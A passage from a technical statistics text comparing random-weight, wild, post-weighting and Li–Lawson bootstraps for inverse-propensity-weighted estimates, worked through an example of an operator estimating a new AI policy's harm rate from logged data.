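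Li and Lawson give the same name to one scheme, which resamples records in proportion to their inverse propensities. Here, "random-weight bootstrap" refers to the general family and "Li–Lawson bootstrap" to their scheme.

The importance weight $w_i$ corrects for the difference between the policies and stays the same in every replicate. To measure how much the estimate varies, the bootstrap also draws a new random weight $G_i$, with mean 1, for every record in each replicate. A harmful B record with an importance weight of 500 and a random weight of 0.3 adds $500 \times 0.3 = 150$ to the sum in that replicate.

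### The procedure

The most common version uses exponential draws:

1. Draw a number $E_i$ for each of the $n$ records, independently, from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Divide each draw by the average of all the draws, so that the random weights $G_i = E_i / \bar E$ sum to $n$.
3. Recompute the estimate with each record's contribution multiplied by $G_i$. For IPS this is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i G_i w_i H_i$, and for SNIPS it is $\sum_i G_i w_i H_i / \sum_i G_i w_i$.
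4. If the estimate depends on a fitted propensity or outcome model, refit that model with the same random weights.
5. Repeat with fresh draws, usually thousands of times, and use the standard deviation or the percentiles of the results as in the ordinary bootstrap.

About 5% of exponential draws are below 0.05 and about 5% are above 3, so a record can have almost no weight in a replicate or count three times, but its weight is never zero. Divided by $n$, the weights follow a uniform Dirichlet distribution, so every way of splitting a total of 1 among the records is equally likely.

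Rubin proposed the method in 1981 as the "Bayesian bootstrap", because its replicates are draws from a Bayesian posterior distribution under a particular, very vague prior. *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (Gotwalt, Xu and colleagues, 2018) lists several other names for it, including the weighted bootstrap and the perturbation bootstrap, and uses it for non-Bayesian confidence intervals.

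### When random weights give a valid interval

Chatterjee and Bose place mild conditions on the weights. The weights must be nonnegative and have mean 1, and their joint distribution must not depend on the order of the records. Their variance must be positive and grow more slowly than $n$, and any two weights must be almost uncorrelated in a large sample. For the bootstrap to reproduce the shape of the estimate's distribution as well as its variance, the weights also need a bounded fourth moment and nearly uncorrelated squares. Whole-number counts and scaled exponential draws meet all these conditions.

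The conditions on the data are harder to meet. For a mean, they concern each record's deviation from the true value, divided by the standard deviation of the sum of all the deviations. The squares of these scaled deviations must add up to about 1, and the largest must be close to zero. In the running example with 10,000 records, the squares add up to about 0.0002 in a log without a harmful B record and to about 5 in a log with one. A harmful B record has a scaled deviation of 2.2. With ten million records it would be 0.07, so the theory does apply to this example once the log is large enough, but the operator's log is too small.

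The choice of weights can matter in small samples. Chatterjee and Bose simulated a time series whose noise alternated between small and large, and estimated the variance of a regression coefficient. The true variance was about 0.11. With 15 observations, the ordinary bootstrap's estimates averaged 0.56, whereas weights drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5 gave an average of 0.13. With 50 observations, the averages were 0.16 and 0.12. The ordinary bootstrap probably did badly because the coefficient is a ratio and some resamples omitted most of the large values in its denominator. In a logistic regression example, however, coverage with the ordinary bootstrap and with exponential weights differed by less than one percentage point in all ten settings.

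### The variance hardly changes

For IPS, we can work out exactly what the exponential weights do. Write $Z_i = w_i H_i$ as before, and let $S^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (Z_i - \bar Z)^2$ be the sample variance of the weighted harms. The ordinary bootstrap variance is $S^2/n$. The scaled exponential weights have variance $(n-1)/(n+1)$, and any two of them have covariance $-1/(n+1)$, because they must sum to $n$. The variance of a replicate, with the log held fixed, is therefore

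$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\frac{n-1}{n+1}\sum_i Z_i^2 - \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i \neq j} Z_i Z_j\right] = \frac{n\sum_i Z_i^2 - \left(\sum_i Z_i\right)^2}{n^2(n+1)} = \frac{S^2}{n+1}.$$

This is slightly *smaller* than the ordinary bootstrap variance. With 10,000 records, the standard error falls by 0.005%.

In the running example, 82% of logs contain no harmful B record. For these logs, every replicate reweights the same ten or so ordinary harms. The one-sided 95% upper limit is again about 0.15%, so the operator would still approve the new policy.

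The two bootstraps differ a little when the log does contain harmful B records. With one such record, the 95% percentile interval from exponential weights runs from about 0.2% to 18.5%, compared with 0.05% to 15% for the ordinary bootstrap. With two, the ordinary bootstrap omits both from about 13.5% of resamples, which keeps its lower limit near 0.1%. The exponential weights always include both, so the lower limit rises to about 1.3%, which is above the true rate. The two-sided percentile interval from exponential weights therefore covers the true rate in about 16% of logs, compared with 18% for the ordinary bootstrap. This doesn't affect the operator's upper limit, but it shows that keeping every record in every replicate doesn't by itself improve coverage.

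From the start, Rubin asked whether it is reasonable to assume, in effect, that the sample already contains every distinct value that could occur (quoted in *Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference*). *Beyond Objective Priors for the Bayesian Bootstrap Analysis of Survey Data* notes that he thought the ordinary bootstrap makes this assumption too. If a log has no harmful B record, the value 500 has not occurred, so the Bayesian bootstrap gives it a posterior probability of zero.

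### More variable weights

Weights more variable than the exponential ones would give wider intervals. A common choice is gamma draws of shape $\alpha$, scaled in the same way. The variance for IPS is then $S^2/(n\alpha + 1)$, so $\alpha = 1$ gives the exponential version and $\alpha = 1/2$ roughly doubles the variance.

Lopes, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, tested both on moderately skewed data from a log-normal distribution. At each of four sample sizes they simulated 1,000 data sets, drew 5,000 replicates from each and recorded how often a 95% percentile interval contained the true mean:

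| Observations | Ordinary bootstrap | Exponential weights ($\alpha = 1$) | More variable weights ($\alpha = 1/2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.7% | 87.8% | 96.5% |
| 50 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 98.8% |
| 200 | 92.4% | 92.3% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 92.8% | 98.9% |

The ordinary bootstrap and the exponential weights are practically indistinguishable. The more variable weights give intervals about 40% wider, which cover the true value too often. Lopes and colleagues explain this with a formula for large samples. If a method's variance is $\rho$ times that of the exponential version, its 95% interval has coverage $2\Phi(1.96\sqrt{\rho}) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 99.4% for $\rho = 2$. They recommend $\alpha = 1/2$ to analysts who want conservative intervals.

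The formula also applies to a newer method, the generative Bayesian bootstrap, which extends the data with simulated future observations. When the number of simulated observations equals the number of real ones, $\rho$ is 1/2 and the predicted coverage is 83%. In the simulations, coverage for the mean was between 75% and 82%. Rescaling the replicates to restore the lost variance raises coverage to the level that exponential weights give. The simulated observations repeat values already in the data, so they could not supply a missing B record either.

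Doubling the variance works here because the original intervals were nearly right. The skewness of the sample mean was about 0.5 in the smallest of these samples, while the skewness of IPS in the running example is about 2.2. The standard errors for the running example, in percentage points, show how little a factor of two achieves there:

| Random weights | Variance of IPS | Log with no harmful B record | Log with one |
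|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number counts (ordinary bootstrap) | $S^2/n$ | 0.030 | 5.0 |
| Exponential ($\alpha = 1$) | $S^2/(n+1)$ | 0.030 | 5.0 |
| More variable ($\alpha = 1/2$) | $S^2/(n/2+1)$ | 0.042 | 7.1 |
| *True standard error* | | *2.24* | *2.24* |

In a log without a harmful B record, the variance would have to be about 5,500 times as large. Suppose the operator somehow knew this and set $\alpha$ to about 0.00008, which gives the right variance. In each replicate, a single record would then usually receive most of the weight, and that record would nearly always be harmless. About 99% of replicates would give a harm rate below one in a million, and a few would give enormous rates. The percentile upper limit would *fall* from 0.15% to practically zero, even though the standard error would be correct.

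A normal interval built from that standard error would avoid this problem, but the operator can't learn the factor from the log. The right factor depends on how often action B causes harm, ranging from 1 if it never does to about 28,000 if it always does. A log without a harmful B record is possible at any harm probability below 100%, and such a log usually contains at most a few B records from which to estimate that probability. Applying the factor of 5,500 to every log would not work either, because a log with one harmful B record would then have a standard error of more than 370 percentage points. Knowing both policies' action probabilities puts a limit on the factor, but reweighting the records doesn't provide that knowledge.

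*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) changes both the weights and how the interval uses them. The bootstrap t divides each replicate's deviation from the original estimate by that replicate's own standard error, which helps when skew makes the estimate and its standard error rise and fall together. The ordinary version has good coverage in small samples, but its intervals are long and vary greatly in length, and some are infinite. Owen draws the weights from a beta distribution, which removes the infinite intervals. In a range of small-sample tests, his intervals were shorter than those of the ordinary bootstrap t, and their coverage was closer to the target than that of the BCa interval, a standard correction of the percentile interval for bias and skew. This could help an operator whose log contains several harmful B records. If the log contains none, the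 replicates' standard errors reflect only the ordinary harms.

### Fewer failed fits

Random weights have a clearer advantage when the analyst must refit a model in every replicate. Gotwalt and colleagues analyse 1,703 aircraft engines, six of which had failed, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes. About 1.7% of ordinary resamples contain at most one failure, which can make the fitting algorithm break down or return an extreme estimate. Exponential weights keep all six failures in every replicate.

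For the parameter that describes how the risk of failure changes with age, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% interval ran from 1.0 to 6.5, and the random-weight interval from 1.2 to 4.4. A likelihood-based interval, which Gotwalt and colleagues trust more than the usual normal approximation, had an upper limit of 3.6. The upper limits differed more for 1,940 rocket launches with three failures, where they were 10,000 for the ordinary bootstrap, 22.9 for random weights and 15.5 for the likelihood method. The random-weight method was more stable in both examples, but each is a single data set with an unknown true value, so we can't tell from them how often the method's intervals contain the true value.

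Greifer (2026) presents *fwb*, an R package that makes the method about as easy to use as the ordinary bootstrap. The user supplies the data and a function that computes the estimate for given record weights. The package offers several weight distributions, including exponential weights and Owen's beta weights, and can compute normal, percentile, bias-corrected and BCa intervals. Greifer writes that the ordinary bootstrap can fail with rare outcomes, rare combinations of characteristics or highly influential observations, and that fractional weights avoid this because they keep every record. The paper's evidence is the engine example, and it reports no coverage simulations. The argument is sound for model fitting, but for a weighted harm rate it applies only to rare events already in the log. Even then, the calculation above shows that fractional weights give practically the same standard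 error as the ordinary bootstrap.

Random weights help operators who have to estimate the logging probabilities. If a log contains three uses of some tool, about 5% of ordinary resamples contain none of them, and a classifier fitted to such a resample can't estimate how often the old policy chose that tool. Random weights avoid these failures, so the analyst doesn't have to decide what to do with replicates that produced no estimate, although the fitted probability still rests on only three records.

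### Post-weighting and wild bootstraps

Another way to avoid failed propensity models is to hold the fitted propensities fixed, as in some of Zhang and colleagues' simulations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the post-weighting bootstrap in *Variance estimation for weighted average treatment effects*. They also tested the wild bootstrap, which computes each record's approximate contribution to the estimate's error and multiplies it by a random number with variance 1, such as a coin flip between −1 and +1, instead of resampling records. The standard error is the spread of the resulting averages.

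Their tests used an augmented estimator, which predicts each patient's outcome with a regression model and then uses the weights to correct the predictions. Its post-weighting bootstrap still refits the outcome model in every resample. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals over 2,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 patients, with a treatment effect that varied between patients:

| Scenario | Ordinary bootstrap, refitting all models | Post-weighting | Wild (coin flips) | Sandwich formula |
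|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, 20% treated, both models correct | 94% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| All patients, 20% treated, outcome model wrong | 78% | 89% | 89% | 72% |
| All patients, 45% treated, outcome model wrong | 84% | 96% | 96% | 81% |
| Treated patients only, 20% treated, both models correct | 94% | 80% | 80% | 94% |

For the average effect over all patients, the post-weighting and wild bootstraps did as well as the ordinary bootstrap when both models were correct, and much better when the outcome model was wrong. Zhang and colleagues advise refitting, but they studied plain weighting. For the augmented estimator of this average, the large-sample variance is the same whether the propensities are known or estimated, so holding them fixed is safe in theory.

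For the effect on treated patients, the propensities help define the group, and holding them fixed made the intervals too narrow. A second wild bootstrap, with an extra term for the error in estimating the propensities, restored coverage to 94%. With only 50 patients, every method except the ordinary bootstrap performed poorly. Li and colleagues recommend the post-weighting and wild bootstraps only for the average effect over everyone.

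Holding an *outcome* model fixed is riskier. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares off-policy estimators on data with known true values, and computes its standard intervals by resampling each record's already computed contribution to the estimate, without refitting any model. For the estimator that relies entirely on an outcome model, these 95% intervals covered the true value only 87% to 91% of the time. Refitting the outcome model in every resample made the interval for the difference between that estimator and an augmented one about twice as wide.

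For IPS with recorded probabilities, the post-weighting bootstrap is identical to the ordinary one. The wild bootstrap multiplies each record's contribution to the error, $(Z_i - \bar Z)/n$, by an independent random number with variance 1. The variance of the sum is then $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i (Z_i - \bar Z)^2$, which is again $S^2/n$.

### One weight per user or per item

The formulas so far assume that records are independent. However, turns in the same conversation can depend on each other, as can requests from the same user or requests that contain the same prompt. Random weights are easy to adapt to this. If only records from the same user depend on each other, the analyst draws one random weight per user and applies it to all of that user's records. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) similarly uses one exponential weight per autonomous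 vehicle for all of that vehicle's logged events.

Weights per user aren't enough if records also share items, such as prompts, documents or code repositories. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, study data of this kind, with Netflix ratings as an example, where ratings by the same viewer are related and so are ratings of the same film. They divide the variance of a single record into a part due to the user, a part due to the item and a remainder. If few records share both the user and the item, the variance of an average over $n$ records is

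$$\frac{\nu_{user}\,\sigma^2_{user} + \nu_{item}\,\sigma^2_{item} + \sigma^2_{rest}}{n},$$

where $\nu_{user}$ is the average, over all records, of the number of records from the same user, and $\nu_{item}$ is the same for items. A bootstrap that treats the records as independent effectively sets both numbers to 1. If 100 users send 100 requests each, $\nu_{user}$ is 100, and the standard error can be up to ten times too small. Unequal use makes this worse. If one automated client sends 2,000 of 10,000 requests and every other user sends one, $\nu_{user}$ is about 400.

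Owen and Eckles independently draw one random weight for each user and one for each item, then give a record from user $u$ about item $v$ the weight $G_u \times G_v$. The weights of two records are therefore positively correlated if the records share a user or an item. McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exactly right for such data, but this one tends to overestimate the variance rather than underestimate it. The product of two independent weights with mean 1 and variance 1 has variance $2 \times 2 - 1 = 3$, so if the records were independent, the estimated variance would be about three times too large and the standard error about 1.7 times too large. The overestimate is small when differences between users or items account for most of the variance.

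The same idea extends to three or more factors. Owen and Eckles apply it to the length of Facebook comments, with separate weights for the commenter, the person who shared the link and the link. *A New Bayesian Bootstrap for Quantitative Trade and Spatial Models* (2025) uses a similar product of weights for data on pairs, such as trade between two countries. Each country has one weight, which applies on either side of a pair. This method would also suit a log of messages between AI agents.

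Independent weights are also practical for very large logs. Computers that each hold part of the log can draw the weights without coordinating, whereas exact resampling must keep the total number of draws fixed across all the computers. Owen and Eckles find that weights of 0 or 2 with equal probability give the most stable variance estimate for a given number of replicates, although the differences between distributions are small.

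Owen and Eckles also offer a simpler correction: multiply the variance from independent records by the largest $\nu$. The operator can count this multiplier directly from the log, unlike the factor of 5,500 for missing harms. Their approximations work less well if a factor has only a few levels or one level dominates, as when a single corporate customer sends most of the traffic.

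## The generalized bootstrap proposed for inverse probability weighting

The random weights described so far have the same distribution for every record, however large its importance weight. In *A Generalized Bootstrap Procedure of the Standard Error and Confidence Interval Estimation*, Li and Lawson (2023) propose a procedure, the Li–Lawson bootstrap, that ties the random weights to the importance weights by drawing a patient more often the less likely the patient was to receive the treatment they got. It is meant for inverse probability of treatment weighting (IPTW) studies in which the analyst regresses the outcome on the treatment and gives each person an inverse-propensity weight.

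Li and Lawson argue that the usual standard error from such a regression can be too small, both because a few weights may be oversized and because the estimated propensities contain error. Analysts often use the ordinary bootstrap's standard error instead. Li and Lawson argue that this can also be too small, because drawing everyone with equal probability is inefficient and does not address the oversized weights.

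Drawing patients in proportion to their weights has some intuitive appeal. A treated patient who had a 2% chance of treatment represents 50 people in the weighted analysis, yet an ordinary resample omits that patient about 37% of the time. Drawing by weight would include the patient in nearly every resample.

### The algorithm

Li and Lawson first proposed the procedure in a preprint, *A generalized bootstrap procedure of the standard error and confidence interval estimation* (2021), two years before the journal version. Let $e_i$ be person $i$'s estimated propensity. A bootstrap that resamples people by their inverse propensities can then run as follows:

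1. Split the data into treated and control groups.
2. In the treated group, give each person a drawing probability proportional to the inverse propensity, $p_i = (1/e_i) / \sum_j (1/e_j)$. In the control group, use $1 - e_i$ in place of $e_i$. The probabilities add up to 1 within each group.
3. Draw from each group with replacement, using these probabilities. Let $m$ be the number of draws from the group and $k_i$ the number of times person $i$ comes up.
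4. Fit the outcome regression to the resample. The analyst can count every draw equally, or correct for the unequal chances by giving person $i$ the weight $k_i/(m p_i)$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, typically 1,000 times, and use the spread of the fitted treatment effects for the standard error and the confidence interval.

The drawing probabilities in step 2 are proportional to the inverse propensity weights in *Estimation and inference for distribution functions and quantile functions* (Donald and Hsu, 2014). Donald and Hsu used these weights to estimate how outcomes would be distributed if everybody received the treatment, or if nobody did. For their tests, they used a simulation method that multiplies each record's contribution to the error by a random number, much like the wild bootstrap. They did not resample people with these probabilities.

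The weight $k_i/(m p_i)$ in step 4 is a standard correction from survey sampling. If a survey is twice as likely to select one household as another, each response from the first household should count half as much. With this correction, the total from the selected households is an unbiased estimate of the population total. In a bootstrap, the population is the observed group of patients, so the corrected version, which uses this weight, estimates the total for those patients. The uncorrected version, which omits the weight, also resamples by inverse propensity but estimates a different quantity.

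### The reported results

Li and Lawson tested their procedure in two simulation studies and applied it to data from the National Educational Longitudinal Study of 1988. They conclude that the procedure had the highest precision of the five they compared, conservative standard errors, and short intervals with the highest coverage.

This combination is odd because higher precision normally means a less variable estimate, while resampling is only supposed to measure how much an estimate varies. A conservative standard error also normally makes an interval longer rather than shorter. Both results are possible because the corrected version changes the estimate as well as its standard error.

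### The inverse weights cancel

To see what the corrected version estimates, we can work out the average weight that a person receives in step 4. In $m$ draws, person $i$ comes up $m p_i$ times on average. The weight $k_i/(m p_i)$ therefore has an average of

$$E\left[\frac{k_i}{m p_i}\right] = \frac{m p_i}{m p_i} = 1$$

for every person, whatever their propensity. A patient who had a 2% chance of treatment comes up often, but each appearance counts for correspondingly little.

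The outcome regression finds the coefficients $\beta$ that solve

$$\sum_i \frac{k_i}{m p_i}\, x_i \left(Y_i - x_i^\top \beta\right) = 0,$$

where $Y_i$ is the outcome and $x_i$ contains the treatment and any other variables in the regression. Averaging over the draws replaces each weight by 1, which leaves the equation for an ordinary, unweighted regression. Except for small errors that shrink as the data set grows, the replicates centre on the unweighted regression. The inverse propensity weights, which were there to remove confounding, have dropped out.

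In the earlier kidney-stone example, surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall (78% against 83%), because doctors had sent the easier cases to the less invasive procedure. The success rates imply that about a quarter of the surgery patients had small stones, compared with nearly four-fifths of the others. If the two groups are equally large, about half of all patients had small stones. Inverse propensity weighting gives both groups this mix, which changes the success rates to about 83% for surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure.

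The corrected version gives the wrong answer when treatment is the only variable in the regression. Among the surgery patients, step 3 draws a patient with a small stone about three times as often as one with a large stone. The resample therefore has about as many small stones as large ones, and its success rate is about 83%, the correct rate. Step 4 then counts each small-stone draw about a third as much as a large-stone draw. The success rate returns to 78%, and the less invasive procedure again looks better.

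The replicates would still centre on the unweighted regression if an analyst replaced the propensities with arbitrary positive numbers, as long as every person had some chance of being drawn. Refitting the propensity model in every replicate, which Zhang and colleagues call the gold standard for bootstrapping weighted estimates, therefore could not correct the centre.

Survey statisticians avoid the problem with a bootstrap for data with unequal selection probabilities. *A Comparison of Existing Bootstrap Algorithms for Multi-Stage Sampling Designs* describes a version by Rao and colleagues, which draws sampling units with equal probability and multiplies each unit's inverse-probability weight by a random factor. With $n$ units and $n-1$ draws, the factor is $n/(n-1)$ times the number of times the unit was drawn. This factor averages 1, so each unit keeps its original weight on average and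 the replicates centre on the weighted estimate.

### When the lost weights do no damage

A regression that discards the inverse weights still gives an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect if it includes every confounder in the right form and the treatment has the same effect on everyone. A simulation that meets these conditions could not reveal that the weights had dropped out. In the kidney-stone example, adding stone size to the regression gives surgery an advantage of about 5 percentage points, with or without the weights. With a hidden confounder, both the weighted and unweighted regressions would fail, because the replicates show how much the estimate varies, not how far it has shifted from the true effect.

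When the regression does adjust for everything, discarding the weights usually makes the estimate more precise, because uneven weights add noise without removing any further bias. The corrected version could then have a conservative standard error and still give shorter intervals than the ordinary bootstrap, as Li and Lawson report. Trimming the weights makes them more equal, which can give part of the same gain but can also introduce bias. But in this setting an analyst could get an even shorter interval by fitting the unweighted regression and using its usual standard error.

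The difference would appear if the effect varied between people. Suppose a population has two equally large groups. In the first group, 10% of people receive the treatment and it has no effect. In the second, 50% receive it and it raises the outcome by 10 points. The average effect is 5 points, and a regression with inverse propensity weights recovers it. An unweighted regression that adjusts for group membership, but assumes a single effect, weights each group by $e(1-e)$, the variance of its treatment. These weights are 0.09 and 0.25, so the regression gives

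$$\frac{0.09 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 10}{0.09 + 0.25} \approx 7.4 \text{ points}.$$

The corrected version's replicates would centre on 7.4, so in a large enough sample the interval would exclude the true average of 5. A conservative standard error would only raise the sample size at which this happens.

Bootstraps that keep the weighting can work when effects vary. *Inference with weights* (2025) tested one that recalculated the weights in each of 1,000 resamples, using 500 simulated data sets of 500 people each. The bootstrap reached its nominal coverage with both inverse propensity weights and entropy balancing, which chooses weights that make the groups' average characteristics match.

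### Why the standard error is conservative

The corrected version usually overstates the standard error of the unweighted regression, because its draws are unequal. A binomial count $k_i$ has variance $m p_i(1 - p_i)$, so the variance of person $i$'s weight is

$$\mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{k_i}{m p_i}\right) = \frac{1-p_i}{m p_i}.$$

In the ordinary bootstrap, $p_i = 1/m$ and this variance is close to 1 for everyone. In the corrected version, it is below 1 for people with a high inverse propensity, who are drawn often, and above 1 for people with a low one, who are drawn rarely.

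For a simple case, take the average outcome of the $m$ treated patients, and let $r_i$ be patient $i$'s deviation from that average. The deviations add up to zero, so the covariances between the counts drop out and the variance of a replicate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{m p_i}.$$

Since $p_i$ is proportional to $1/e_i$, the factor $1/(m p_i)$ equals $e_i$ times the average inverse propensity in the group. If the size of the deviations is unrelated to the propensities, the variance becomes

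$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} \times \text{average}(e) \times \text{average}(1/e),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average squared deviation. The correct variance for an unweighted average is $\sigma^2/m$. The product of the two averages is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when all propensities are the same.

If half the treated patients had a propensity of 50% and the other half 5%, the product would be $0.275 \times 11$, or about 3.0, and the standard error would be 1.7 times too large. More uneven propensities give wider intervals. The extra width is unrelated to the variance of the weighted estimate, because the replicates don't centre on that estimate, though it can look like appropriate caution about extreme weights.

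*Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) gives the general rule that resampling has to mimic how the study drew its sample. The paper's example is a trial that randomised patients in balanced blocks. If the bootstrap ignores the blocks, its standard errors are too large. The Li–Lawson bootstrap breaks the rule because the original data set included each person with equal chances and the resamples don't.

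The standard error is also not always conservative. The formula gives less influence to deviations among patients with low propensities, so it can understate the variance when their outcomes vary much more than other patients' outcomes. In the example with propensities of 50% and 5%, the standard error is too small if the squared deviations are more than ten times as large in the 5% half as in the 50% half. This matters for harm rates because most of their variance comes from a few records with very low logging probabilities.

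### Using the draws without the cancelling weight

The uncorrected version counts every draw equally. Its replicates centre on the weighted estimate because the resampling already applies the inverse weights.

Spreafico, Ieva and Fiocco (2024) describe a procedure of this kind in *Causal effect of chemotherapy received dose intensity on survival outcome*, citing Li and Lawson, as well as Donald and Hsu, for its unequal sampling. They studied 276 patients with osteosarcoma, a rare bone cancer, to find whether receiving less intense chemotherapy than planned affects survival. They divided the patients into six groups, by three levels of intensity and by whether the tumour had responded well or poorly to chemotherapy before surgery. They drew as many patients from each group as it contained, with probabilities proportional to the patients' inverse propensity weights. They repeated this 1,000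 times and used the middle 95% of the estimated effects as the interval. They do not describe any weight that cancels the unequal draws.

Spreafico and colleagues use stabilised weights, in which the numerator is the probability of the patient's treatment intensity given the tumour's response. The numerator is the same for everyone within each of the six groups, so it doesn't affect the drawing probabilities.

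This version has the right centre but the wrong variance. Take the weighted mean of an outcome in a group of $m$ patients, $\mu = \sum_i p_i Y_i$. The usual large-sample variance of this mean, with the weights held fixed, and the variance of the resampled means are

$$\sum_i p_i^2 (Y_i - \mu)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i (Y_i - \mu)^2.$$

The second formula gives the variance for $m$ independent patients drawn from the target population. It doesn't account for many of the draws being copies of the same few people. If the deviations are about equally large at all weights, the second variance is $ESS/m$ times the first, where ESS is the group's effective sample size. The standard error would then be about 29% too small if the ESS were half the group's size, and 68% too small if it were a tenth.

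The formula is only a guide for the osteosarcoma study, because Spreafico and colleagues use a survival model to estimate differences in average survival time within five years. They report that patients whose tumours had responded poorly gained 10.2 months on average from reduced intensity and 15.4 months from highly reduced intensity. The intervals around these gains are probably too narrow, by an amount that depends on how uneven the weights were. They also don't reflect the error in estimating the propensities, because the drawing probabilities are fixed before the first draw. The groups were also small. If tumour response is unrelated to treatment intensity, as their test suggests, only about 26 patients had both a good response and the standard intensity.

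### Copying the procedure to a harm rate

The operator could apply the Li–Lawson bootstrap to an AI log by treating actions as treatments. The log has no treated and control groups to compare, so the simplest version draws from all $n$ records together, with $p_i$ proportional to $1/\pi_{old}(A_i \mid X_i)$. With the correcting weight from step 4, the harm rate in a replicate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{k_i}{n p_i}\, H_i.$$

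Each weight again averages 1, so the replicates centre on $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i$, the share of harmful records in the log. This share estimates the *old* policy's harm rate (0.102% in the running example), not the new policy's (1.095%).

The calculation does not use the new policy's probabilities, so a policy that never takes action B would get the same estimate and interval as one that always does. Adjusting for confounders in an outcome regression can't fix this, because the operator is averaging harm labels, not fitting a model of how actions cause harm.

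Suppose a log of 10,000 records has one harmful B record and ten ordinary harms. The B record has an inverse logging probability of 10,000, and the inverse probabilities of the other 9,999 records add up to about the same amount. The B record therefore gets about 5,000 of the 10,000 draws. Each of these draws counts for 1/5,000, so the record's total weight averages about 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. Each of the other records also has an average weight of 1, but with a standard deviation of 1.4.

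The most informative record in the log thus adds almost nothing to the standard error. The replicates centre on 11 harms in 10,000, or 0.11%, with a standard error of 0.045 percentage points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is below 0.2%, whereas the ordinary bootstrap gives a limit far above the operator's threshold of 0.5% on the same log. An operator using the corrected version would approve the new policy on almost every log, compared with about 82% of logs using the ordinary bootstrap.

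### Restoring the importance weights

The obvious repair is to put the importance weight $w_i$ back into the estimate. If the operator also makes the drawing probabilities proportional to the importance weights, so that $p_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$, a replicate becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{k_i}{n p_i}\, w_i H_i = \bar w \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n k_i H_i,$$

where $\bar w$ is the average importance weight in the log. The importance weight cancels against the drawing probability, and all that remains is to draw records in proportion to $w$, count the harmful draws and multiply their share by $\bar w$. Without the factor $\bar w$, which is usually close to 1, this is the procedure that Spreafico and colleagues describe, applied to one group.

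The replicates now centre on the IPS estimate, or on SNIPS if the operator leaves out $\bar w$. To find their variance, let $q$ be the SNIPS estimate, which is the probability that a single draw is harmful. The number of harmful draws is binomial, so the variance of the replicates is

$$\bar w^2\, \frac{q(1-q)}{n}.$$

This is essentially the variance of an ordinary proportion from $n$ fresh requests served by the new policy. The relationship is exact when we average over repeated logs. Since $\bar w q$ is the IPS estimate $\bar Z$, we can also write the variance as $(\bar w \bar Z - \bar Z^2)/n$. The averages of $\bar w \bar Z$ and $\bar Z^2$ both contain the large term $E_{old}[w^2 H]/n$, which cancels in the difference and leaves

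$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{V(1-V)}{n}.$$

The term that cancels is the one that accounts for the extra variance from reweighting. In the running example, the formula gives a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, while the true standard error of IPS is 2.24 points. The generalized bootstrap's variance is on average about 460 times too small, whereas the ordinary bootstrap's is right on average.

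The table compares the procedures for two logs, each with ten ordinary harms. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Procedure | No B record: centre | No B record: standard error | One harmful B record: centre | One harmful B record: standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap of IPS | 0.095% | 0.03 | 5.1% | 5.0 |
| Li–Lawson, corrected version | 0.10% | 0.03 | 0.11% | 0.045 |
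| Li–Lawson, importance weights restored | 0.095% | 0.03 | 5.1% | 0.22 |
| *True harm rate and standard error of IPS* | *1.095%* | *2.24* | *1.095%* | *2.24* |

Without a B record, all the importance weights are equal, and so are the drawing probabilities. The operator therefore gets the same upper limit of about 0.15% as before.

When the log contains one harmful B record, the restored version does much worse than the ordinary bootstrap. The record has a weight of 500 out of a total of 10,000, so it makes up 5% of the draws. It appears between about 457 and 543 times in 95% of replicates, so the procedure treats one harmful action as if the operator had observed about 500. The 95% interval runs from about 4.7% to 5.5% and misses the true rate of 1.095%, whereas the ordinary bootstrap's very wide interval includes it. Because logs without a harmful B record also give intervals that miss,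 coverage falls from 18% to almost zero.

Making fewer draws would help a little. Reducing the number of draws from 10,000 to 386, roughly this log's effective sample size, would raise the standard error to about 1.1 points. That is less than a quarter of the 5.0 points from the usual formula, and the interval would still miss the true rate.

A longer log would not fix the restored procedure either. Its standard error and the true one both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it stays about 21 times too small. With a million records, the ordinary bootstrap's normal interval covers the true harm rate about 94% of the time, while the restored procedure's interval covers it about 9% of the time. The restored procedure's interval extends only 0.02 percentage points on either side of the estimate, and each harmful B record adds 0.05 points to the estimate, so the interval covers the true rate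 only when the log contains exactly the expected 20 harmful B records.

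## What trimming and stabilising the weights do to the estimate

None of the bootstraps described so far handles a weight of 500 well. Analysts therefore often change the weights before bootstrapping, and they call several different changes "stabilising".

### Three operations with one name

In medical studies, a stabilised weight usually has the overall share of treated patients in its numerator instead of 1. If 20% of patients receive a treatment, a treated patient with a 2% propensity gets a weight of 10 instead of 50. But the weights of all the other treated patients also fall to a fifth of their former values. In a self-normalised mean over the treated group, the share $s$ appears in both sums and cancels:

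$$\frac{\sum_i (s/e_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_i s/e_i} = \frac{\sum_i Y_i/e_i}{\sum_i 1/e_i}.$$

The estimate, its standard error and the group's effective sample size stay the same, but the effect of a fixed trimming threshold changes. A threshold of 20 would affect the weight of 50 but not the weight of 10.

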